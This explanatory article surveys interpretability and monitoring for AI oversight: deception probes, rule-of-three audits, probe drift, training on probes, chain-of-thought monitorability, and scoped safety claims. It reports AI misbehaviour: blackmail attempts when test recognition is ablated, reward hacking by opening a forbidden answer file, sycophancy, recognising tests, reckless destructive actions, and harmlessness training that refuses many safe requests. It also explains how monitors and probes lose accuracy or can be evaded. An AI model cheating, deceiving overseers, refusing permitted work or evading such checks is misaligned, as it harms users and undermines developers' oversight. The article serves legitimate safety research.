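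To find out why, the researchers separated truth from three things that usually go with it. In one test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would classify "[11]" as honest. The other tests made the false answer more probable, or gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

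A new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three tests. This is encouraging, but the same team designed the probe and the tests, and a probe can pass all three while tracking something they don't test for.

The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model's default assistant character believes, so a flat-earther character's sincere claims count as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead judge the free-user denial by what the active character believes, so the probe may have been right not to flag it. Whether the probe missed a lie depends on the definition, but under either one, the clean reading applies only to the character that was active at the time.

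Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that if a model misbehaves only when a malicious character is active, an audit that never activates that character may find no risk. They think ambitious audits before release will need a better understanding of these characters.

### Counting clean runs

Tests of behaviour have a similar problem. If an event has probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

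(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts an upper limit of 3/180, or about 1.7%, on Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate, given no blackmail in 180 runs. Researchers would need 30,000 runs without blackmail to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

The limit given by the rule of three applies only to the unaltered model on the prompts tested. After Gurnee and colleagues ablated the model's recognition of the test, the rate was about 7%, four times the limit. This result doesn't contradict the limit, because the ablation changed the model.

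Even for those prompts, 180 may overstate the sample size, because the runs came from only six versions of the scenario. If the outcome depended mainly on the version, the effective sample would be closer to six than to 180, and six clean results are compatible with a rate of up to 39%.

The same rule applies to readings, with an adjustment for missed cases. If an instrument detects X in 30% of the cases where it is present, and raises no alarm in 180 independent cases, the upper limit on how often X occurs is 3 / (180 × 0.3), or about 5.6%. The limit again covers only cases like those in the sample.

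### Several explanations can fit one network

An auditor might also try to show that a harmful mechanism is absent by explaining a behaviour completely with a harmless one. This works only if no other explanation fits equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or by checking for "A without B" and "B without A" separately and then combining the results.

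The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each possible match by changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then checking whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the causal tests didn't settle which algorithm the network used.

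As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. But none of the networks in the experiments on size had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Many of these explanations are probably closely related, since one circuit can contain another, so the totals may exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues also accept that several explanations may be fine if each one predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That standard suits an engineer who wants to fix an error, but it is less useful for showing that something is absent. A claim about hidden aims concerns what the network computes internally, and two explanations can disagree about that even when they predict the same outputs.

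The result may not extend to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference in scale, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### A search that can find anything

The other theoretical limit concerns how freely an auditor may search. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. To decide which parts correspond, they train a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables.

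Researchers usually restrict this map to linear functions, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm can match any network perfectly under certain assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network performs the task.

Their experiments did not rely on the last of these assumptions. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The researchers matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. With a sufficiently complex map, the match reached 100%. The map had evidently performed computation that the researchers would otherwise have attributed to the model.

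The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. They don't claim that researchers could always learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the problem. With linear maps, the match for the sentence task approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

But there is good evidence that models store some concepts in a non-linear form, which a linear search could miss. An auditor who wants to rule X out may therefore overlook it with a restricted search, but an unrestricted search may find X in every network, including random ones. In the notation above, an unrestricted search has both *d* and *f* close to 1, so its alarms carry no information and it almost never gives a clean reading.

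### What a real guarantee looks like

A proof about a model covers every input in a defined set, so it doesn't depend on which inputs an auditor tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents such proofs for 151 tiny transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights.

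The researchers first worked out how the models pick the largest number. A model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The model then copies whatever it attends to.

Their theorems have the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*

and the aim is to find a high *b* with little computation. The most direct proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. It needs no interpretability at all. However, it becomes impossible for language models, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

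A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. One such proof relies on the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the worst case for everything else. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with the amount of computation rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
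|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation of how the model works | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete. An ordinary ablation would set the unexplained parts to zeros or averages, but a proof has to allow for the values that would do the most damage. Small errors in different parts might cancel out in practice, yet the proof has to allow for them adding up unless someone can show that they cancel.

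Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle. The direct path, which carries the last number straight to the output, contributes almost nothing to the models' answers. Yet two proofs that simplified this path gave guarantees of 63.3% and 0.0003%, because they used different methods to bound what the simplification left out.

Even a strong guarantee of this kind could allow a rare, deliberate error, because a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% permits errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The method also needs a formal definition of the property being checked, which is easy to write for "outputs the largest number" but which nobody has for "doesn't deceive the user".

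Later work has extended the approach to somewhat harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained meaningful guarantees for models that learned modular addition and more general operations on mathematical groups. More detailed explanations gave better guarantees. Larger models are difficult mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand, so the paper explores deriving them from a dictionary of features. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof.

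Other researchers have settled for guarantees about part of a model or a small range of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from one input and certify statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, for all sufficiently small changes to that input. An overseer usually worries about inputs that nobody has thought of, and these may lie outside the range that a certificate covers.

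*BlockCert* (2025) describes a way to replace a transformer's blocks with extracted versions and certify how closely each one matches. Let εᵢ be the largest error in block *i*, and *Lᵢ* the most by which that block can amplify a change in its input. Then

total error ≤ Σ εᵢ × (product of *Lⱼ* over all later blocks *j*)

If no block amplifies changes, the errors simply add. But if each block in a 32-block model could amplify a change by 1.5 times, the bound would multiply an error in the first block by 1.5³¹, or almost 300,000. A bound that loose would make the certificate worthless, even if the true error were tiny.

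*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also cites work that finds circuits with provable agreement over a continuous region of inputs. It notes that both this approach and compact proofs currently work on small models. No one has proved in this way that a frontier language model lacks a hidden aim.

### Two views of what interpretability can promise

Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that neither interpretability nor any other current method will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He had previously believed that interpretability might. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can give overseers the answers they want, but its internal processing would be much harder to fake. Nanda agrees that questioning a model has this weakness, but thinks the argument overlooks equally serious weaknesses in reading its internals.

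Nanda's best argument is that current tools can't show that deception is absent. They leave errors and miss features, and a model may contain many odd special cases that fit no tidy explanation. To rule out deception, an overseer would have to know how much of the model needs explaining. Nanda asks whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough, and nobody knows. He is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, which fits the arithmetic above, since a good alarm doesn't require high coverage.

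One possible answer is to run only the part of a model that people understand and discard the rest. Nanda accepts this in principle but doubts it is practical. He also worries that features with clear labels could carry other information in exactly how strongly they activate.

He still wants overseers to use interpretability as one layer among several, with probes that take few resources to run triggering checks that take more. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 20% of bad cases and a probe misses 30%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 6%. If the probe catches nothing that the text monitor misses, they still miss 20%. A mediocre instrument can therefore be valuable if it catches cases that the others miss.

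Nanda also admits that his forecast could be wrong. Models might become easier to read if people build them differently, and he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers could achieve.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much more hopeful. The essay dates from April 2025, according to Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025). Amodei wants a check, like an MRI scan for AI, that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again.

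Amodei bases his case partly on how fast the field had moved. By 2025, he writes, researchers could trace a model's steps and identify millions of its concepts, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He also cites an auditing game that several teams won, some with the help of interpretability. He compares the alternative, relying on behaviour, to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. He thinks even partial progress is worthwhile, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

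Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly on a true MRI for AI between 2030 and 2035, but he worried that extremely powerful systems might arrive first, possibly in 2026 or 2027.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they appear to. Amodei hopes to detect most problems rather than prove that a model has none, and he opposed requiring such scans because the practice was too immature. Nanda first wrote his argument as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then revised it because Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly say that. They differ mainly over how high detection rates can get. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar kinds of cases in new generations of models.

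Results from 2026 give Amodei some grounds for optimism. An auditing agent used written descriptions of activations to find the root of a planted flaw without access to training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents that had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. On one large Qwen model, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a language model that read the transcripts, when both were set to flag 1% of harmless steps. The probe also used a fraction of the compute. These findings support Nanda's proposal to use probes as a first layer that needs little compute.

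The year's evidence on clean readings supports Nanda's view. Eight earlier probes each failed a basic test of what they were tracking. A newer probe caught 94% of false denials in one setting, but at its threshold it did no better than chance in another. Nanda remained cautious in October 2026, when he said that Cammarata's findings about neurons didn't significantly change the big picture.

Anthropic's 2027 goal is still open, and it will be hard to tell whether it has been met. Doctors learn how often a scan misses a disease by tracking which patients later turn out to have had it, but overseers have a comparable record only for flaws that were deliberately planted in a model.

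## Do readings stay valid when the model is trained further?

A detection rate applies to the weights it was measured on, but developers keep changing those weights to teach the model something new or to fix a fault found in an audit. An instrument that works on one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) can fail on the next for two reasons. Ordinary training may shift the representations the instrument reads. Developers may also train on the reading itself, or on something closely tied to it, so that the reading changes even if the state behind it doesn't.

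### Drift under ordinary training

A probe keeps working as long as the two groups it separates stay apart along its direction. If training rotates the difference between the groups' average activations by an angle θ without changing its length, the difference along the old direction shrinks to cos θ of its original size. A 50° rotation leaves about 64%, which may be enough.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to give fewer harmful answers and found that the direction for harmfulness turned under every method they tried. In one run it turned by about 50°, yet the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. The AUROC was 0.86 or 0.87 after training with two conventional methods, which learned from a separate model's judgements of harmfulness. These runs were far shorter than the training that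 separates two releases of a commercial model.

AUROC also doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores, which can change the false alarm rate of a monitor with a fixed threshold. Suppose scores on harmless text follow a bell curve, and the threshold gives 2% false alarms. If training raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC stays the same but the false alarm rate rises to about 6%.

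Training can also change what a word in a reading means. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a Claude model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the model before post-training, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels", even when the dose was safe.

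The word "fictional" matters more to overseers, because it was among the words whose removal led Sonnet 4.5 to attempt blackmail. After post-training, "fictional" often ranked high at the start of the model's turn when the system prompt told the model to play a character, which never happened in the earlier version. An overseer who used the earlier version as a baseline and took "fictional" as a sign that the model suspects a test would get false alarms from ordinary role-play.

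### What to refit and what to retest

| Instrument | What depends on the old weights | What to redo | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Direction and threshold | Refit on stored, labelled examples | Detection and false alarm rates on examples not used for fitting |
| SAE | Dictionary and feature labels | Retrain, unless the old dictionary still reconstructs well | Rise in loss with the reconstruction; labels of the features in use |
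| J-lens | Average Jacobian and unembedding matrix | Recompute on about 1,000 passages | Which layers give sensible readings; swaps and ablations |
| NLA | Both of its models | Train further on new activations | FVE, rate of false claims, success on planted flaws |

Probes take the least work to update. An overseer who has kept the labelled examples can run the new checkpoint on them, check how well the old probe still works, and then fit a new one. Recomputing the J-lens is also straightforward, since it needs no labels. But as the Tylenol example shows, the overseer still has to find out which readings are normal for the new checkpoint.

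If overseers retrain an SAE on the updated model, a feature missing from the new dictionary doesn't show that the model has lost the concept, because dictionaries differ even between SAEs trained on the same activations. Keeping the old dictionary avoids this problem, but it has no features for concepts the model has learned since. Those concepts end up in the reconstruction error, where Wu and Che searched for planted objectives.

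An NLA depends on the old checkpoint more than other tools do, because both of its models start as copies of the target. If that checkpoint predates a flaw, the NLA would lack the inherited knowledge that probably helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA find a hidden aim. Retraining an NLA takes too much compute to repeat at every checkpoint of a long run.

Fel and colleagues measured drift only in probes, so their results don't show how well the other three instruments carry over after further training. The question is becoming practical. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Goodfire is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, and that its main task is to monitor training runs.

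### When training fills in the reading

Gurnee and colleagues also deliberately changed a model's readings, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They reasoned that if a model's silent reasoning uses words it could say, then changing what it would say if asked should change how it reasons even without being asked.

The researchers took 10,000 task prompts from environments that Anthropic uses for training and had Claude Haiku 4.5 start on each task. They cut each transcript off at a random turn and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a suitable answer, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The model then wrote two to four paragraphs applying the relevant principles to the task. The researchers removed the principles from the transcript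 and trained the model only on its answer, so it never practised doing the task more honestly.

It became more honest anyway, even when nobody asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty scores on two tests fell from 0.25 to 0.07 and from 0.38 to 0.05, and words like "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" filled the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated these words' directions, the scores went back up to 0.22 and 0.23. The share of the improvement that the ablation undid was

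first test: (0.22 − 0.07) / (0.25 − 0.07) ≈ 83%

second test: (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.38 − 0.05) ≈ 55%

The model evidently used these representations. On the second test, almost half of the improvement remained after the ablation, either because it had another cause or because the ablation missed part of what the training had added.

The word "honest" in this model's readings is no longer independent evidence of honesty, because training has made it likely to appear whether or not the model is about to behave well. In terms of Bayes' rule, *d* and *f* have moved closer together, so seeing the word changes the odds less. The same words could appear in a model whose conduct hadn't improved. Overseers can use ablation to test whether the words affect the model's behavior.

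### Rewarding a model according to a probe

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, from February 2026, describes using probes to decide what to reward when training Google's Gemma 3 12B, whereas counterfactual reflection training doesn't use the lens for this purpose. The probes detect hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Gemma's hallucinations fell by 58%, and the probes could still serve as a monitor afterwards.

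In November, Fel and colleagues extended the approach to image models and to language models with up to 32 billion weights. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models they tested were roughly 1/300 the size of frontier systems.

One of their experiments concerned reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) had already reported a clear internal signal that accompanies it. Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B number puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A second file contained the target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. The model could also succeed honestly, because the prompt gave a range and the target was always its lowest value. A correct answer on attempt *n* earned

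*r* = 0.8 + 0.2/*n*

and a failure earned nothing. The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on a probe:

*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*, with λ at most 0.4

The value *s* is how many standard deviations the probe's highest reading in a run lay above the average of a group of 32 runs. A run one standard deviation above average could lose 0.4, while solving the puzzle on the first attempt instead of a later one gained less than 0.2.

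With the ordinary reward, the model went from opening the forbidden file in about 15% of runs to opening it in 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With the probe penalty, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the runs in which it cheated worked in only one of three repetitions.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the models had never trained on. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of games. It did so in 99% after ordinary training on the number puzzles, but in at most 0.4% when that training included the probe penalty.

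A second experiment dealt with sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon an answer when a user objects to it. A standard stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had made the open OLMo models more sycophantic, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the examples to be sycophantic. Filtering the data therefore did little. Fel and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the sycophancy direction *v* when it preferred one answer to the other:

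penalty = λ × average of [(*g*·*v*)(*a*·*v*)]²

Here *a* is the activation and *g* lists how fast the preference changes with each number in *a*. The penalty is zero if the model represents sycophancy but its preference doesn't depend on it. The penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level while the model still gained the abilities this stage of training is meant to teach.

### Did the probes stay accurate?

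To find out whether they could still monitor these models, Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original probe:

1. The original probe, unchanged
2. A new linear probe at the same layer
3. A nonlinear probe at the same layer
4. A probe at another layer
5. A separate model that reads the input or output

If a reading fails at level 1 but succeeds at level 2, the concept has moved but is still easy to read. Success only at level 5 wouldn't show that the trained model's own activations can be read.

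The results depended on how the probe was used in training. Either the penalty affected only which runs the model learned to imitate, or training also adjusted the activations the probe was scoring. The table compares the original probe with a new linear one. Puzzle scores are balanced accuracy, and the others are AUROCs.

| Experiment | Before training | Original probe afterwards | New linear probe |
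|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, penalty affects only the choice of runs | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Puzzles, training also adjusts the scored activations | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, scored activations adjusted, 50 updates | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| The same, 400 updates | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.30 is worse than guessing. The probe now tends to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, so an overseer who kept using it would tend to trust the harmful answers more.

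Fel and colleagues call the original probe largely reliable in the milder cases. That is generous for the first row, where the average error rate rose from 2% to between 10 and 13%. If the probe were used to monitor thousands of transcripts, that increase could make most of its alarms false.

A linear probe can miss information that is still in the model. In an image model that classified birds, researchers erased the linear trace of the background, land or water, at one layer. The original probe's AUROC there fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. An overseer using only linear probes at the earlier layer would have concluded that the information was gone.

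These tests also differ from real monitoring because the researchers ran each checkpoint on fixed sets of transcripts and answers, many of them written by the original model. A monitor in use has to read whatever the trained model writes, including any new way of cheating it has learned.

### Should developers train on internal signals?

One argument for including probes in the reward is that other methods fail. Developers can't filter out sycophancy if hardly any example looks sycophantic, and rewarding correct answers taught Qwen to cheat. Thomas Fel and colleagues also point out that training already puts pressure on monitoring, for instance when developers notice a hack and adjust the rewards, so keeping probes out of the reward doesn't fully protect them. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to use.

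Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough, depending partly on whether the gains justify the human effort needed to identify the patterns. She commented on a draft of the paper, so she isn't entirely an outsider.

Critics object that once a developer trains on a probe, it no longer provides the evidence it did before. Training can leave a model with a state that a readout no longer detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn of the same risk with monitors that read text, which may be useful early in training but miss cheating later. Keeping a second probe in reserve at another layer may not help. When Fel and colleagues' training adjusted the activations at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

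The success of refitting is only partly reassuring, because refitting needs labelled examples. Overseers can tell from a transcript whether a model opened a forbidden file, but verified examples of strategic deception are scarce. If a deception probe stopped working after a developer trained on it, overseers might be unable to detect the failure or fit a new probe.

An accurate probe can also make a poor reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, found that a probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly in a very small Qwen model working on similar number puzzles. When they added the same probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. Fel and colleagues saw a milder failure in long training runs on harmfulness, where the model began to moralise or repeat refusals, which scored as harmless. Even their best harmlessness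 runs refused 14 to 20% of safe requests.

Hu and colleagues propose an alternative to lowering the reward when the monitor flags a run as cheating. They confine what the model learns from that run to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, though they used only small models and simple monitors.

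On present evidence, training on a probe is defensible where overseers can label the behaviour by other means and retest the probe at every checkpoint. They cannot yet do either for strategic deception. The results also come from short runs on small models, and the harmfulness results come from a single run of each setting. Fel and colleagues leave open whether monitoring would still work after training frontier models.

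### The written chain of thought

Most overseers currently rely on a different kind of reading, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can read it without interpretability tools, but it too can change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

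OpenAI keeps the chain of thought away from automated graders during training, so that the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that merely looks good. Monitoring still became harder. One possible reason is that training on a model's final outputs alone can make its written reasoning less informative. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from November 2025, describes this effect, which is called feedback spillover. Another possible reason is that a more capable model can do more of the work without writing it down. Before Anthropic uses a significant change to its algorithms in training, it now assesses how the change affects monitoring, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

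Probes have an advantage over the chain of thought when a model is trained further. If the model stops writing down a step but still carries it out internally, its activations must contain some trace of that step, and an overseer with labelled examples may be able to fit a new probe to it.

Developers may also be able to make the chain of thought more informative again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards written reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three model organisms whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. However, reasoning can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it. For example, a model could write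 "I will recommend the first product" without mentioning that someone had paid for the recommendation.

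## How should claims about a model's internals be worded, and who can check them?

A system card is a developer's own account of what a new model can do and how it performed in safety tests. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that "our interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

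"Indicate" is suitably cautious, but "is aware" could rest on several kinds of evidence. For example, a lens may have listed words like "fraud" while the model acted, or an ablation may have changed what the model did next. The sentence also omits how often the same reading appears when the model is doing something harmless. No summary has room for all these details, but an overseer who wants to rely on the claim needs them, as does anyone who wants to check it.

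### What a scoped claim states

A scoped claim states the conditions under which it holds. The following list is a synthesis based on how readings have failed in experiments, not an official standard. A scoped claim should give:

- the checkpoint, ideally with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file that changes if any weight changes;
- the instrument and its version, since two lenses can disagree about the same activation;
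- the layers and token positions read;
- the inputs, including the system prompt and who the user appeared to be;
- the concepts searched for, with any word lists;
- the detection rate on known positives, and how researchers made those positives;
- the false alarm rate, with the threshold and the unit it applies to;
- any corroboration by another method;
- what would make the claim lapse, such as further training.

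Readers can easily overlook whether a false alarm rate is per token or per transcript, and the difference is large. If errors are independent, a rate of one false alarm per million tokens produces an alarm in nearly one in ten harmless transcripts of 100,000 tokens.

Corroboration is easy to overstate. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the card's evaluators came largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Some NLA results have the same weakness, because Claude models wrote the summaries used in training and judged the NLA's claims. A judge from a different developer would be more independent, and finding a fault in the training data, like the one that caused the Russian replies, is even stronger corroboration.

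The verb in a claim should also match the evidence. A probe result supports saying that information "is decodable" from a model's activations, but not that the model "uses" it. A failed search supports only "we did not find it".

### Rewriting "the model has no hidden goals"

Nobody could check this sentence, because it covers every possible goal on every possible input and gives no method. Suppose it is based on an audit of a coding agent, with the following hypothetical results. The auditors ran a deception probe on 3,000 transcripts, at a threshold that flags 1% of honest ones. The probe flagged 34 transcripts, and reviewers who read them found no deception. In earlier tests on 12 models with planted aims, the probe had caught 60% of deceptive transcripts.

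The auditors can begin by naming the aim they looked for and admitting that they only searched for it:

> We found no sign that the model aims to deceive its developer about its work.

"Hidden goals" could include anything down to a fondness for chocolate in recipes, whereas reviewers have some chance of recognising deception about work when they see it. The sentence is now about a search, but it still doesn't say where the auditors looked. A second version does:

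> In 3,000 coding transcripts from checkpoint 7f3a, we found no sign that the model aimed to deceive its developer about its work. We ran version 2 of our deception probe at layer 40, averaged its scores over the model's own tokens, and read all 34 transcripts it flagged.

Another team with access to the checkpoint and the transcripts could repeat this. Readers can also see that the audit didn't cover ordinary chat. They still don't know whether the probe would have caught anything, so the third version keeps the second and adds:

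> At this threshold, the probe flags 1% of honest transcripts, and it flagged 60% of deceptive transcripts from 12 models with planted aims. If it detects real deception at the same rate, and our reviewers recognise that deception, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 600 transcripts of this kind contain any. A separate monitor that reads only the text also found none. This result no longer applies if the model receives further training or new tools, and we will recheck it when a better detection method is available.

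The limit comes from the rule of three, adjusted for missed cases:

3 / (3,000 × 0.6) ≈ 0.0017, or about 1 in 600

The claim's weakest point is the assumption that real deception is as easy to catch as planted deception. If the probe caught only 10% of real cases, the limit would be 1 in 100.

Readers can also use the error rates to check the audit itself. A probe that flags 1% of honest transcripts should flag about 30 of 3,000, so 34 flags is unremarkable. If the probe had flagged none, it probably would not have been working properly on these transcripts.

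A board or a minister is unlikely to read all of this. A shorter version can keep the most important number, the test's miss rate: "One test of coding transcripts found no deception, but it misses four in ten planted cases."

An organisation that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers has divided the same sentence up in another way. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the concern is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Apollo wants developers to be able to make four claims with confidence:

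1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning.

These are easier to check because each needs its own kind of evidence, such as training rewards for the first and usage records for the third. Readings of internals could help most with the fourth, which is a claim about a detection rate. The third depends on the fourth, since a developer can know that subversion never happened only if it would have noticed it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators organise all their work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. That will be difficult unless developers word those claims so that evidence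 could count against them.

### What developers conclude from internal evidence

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a broad alignment assessment that covers reward hacking, sabotage capability and evaluation awareness, among other things. Interpretability helped explain particular incidents in the pre-release audit, including the Russian replies and the rigged calculator tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for generating hypotheses, and they hedge their measurements of evaluation awareness because they have no ground truth to check them against.

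In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic similarly uses behavioural tests to compare the model with others, and internal evidence to examine misconduct that had already shown up in behaviour. On the tests, Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. The internal evidence makes the misconduct look worse. This is a sensible use of interpretability, because a claim that something bad is present in a model needs much less support than a claim that nothing bad is.

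Two outside reviews suggest that misalignment in Opus 4.6 was harder to rule out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post, METR gave a rating of "Uncertain" for its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals. Its main concern was that staged opportunities to misbehave are less informative if the model can recognise them as artificial. Apollo tested the model before release and found no egregious misalignment. But according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's readings of evaluation awareness evidently hadn't resolved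 either reviewer's doubts.

OpenAI has started to organise its evidence into safety cases, which other safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

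The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one of OpenAI's guidelines is for developers to track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block training. Such a threshold means little unless the developer also specifies how to measure recognition. For example, if training stopped whenever an NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts, false alarms alone could stop it if the developer sampled 100 tokens from each transcript, but not 50.

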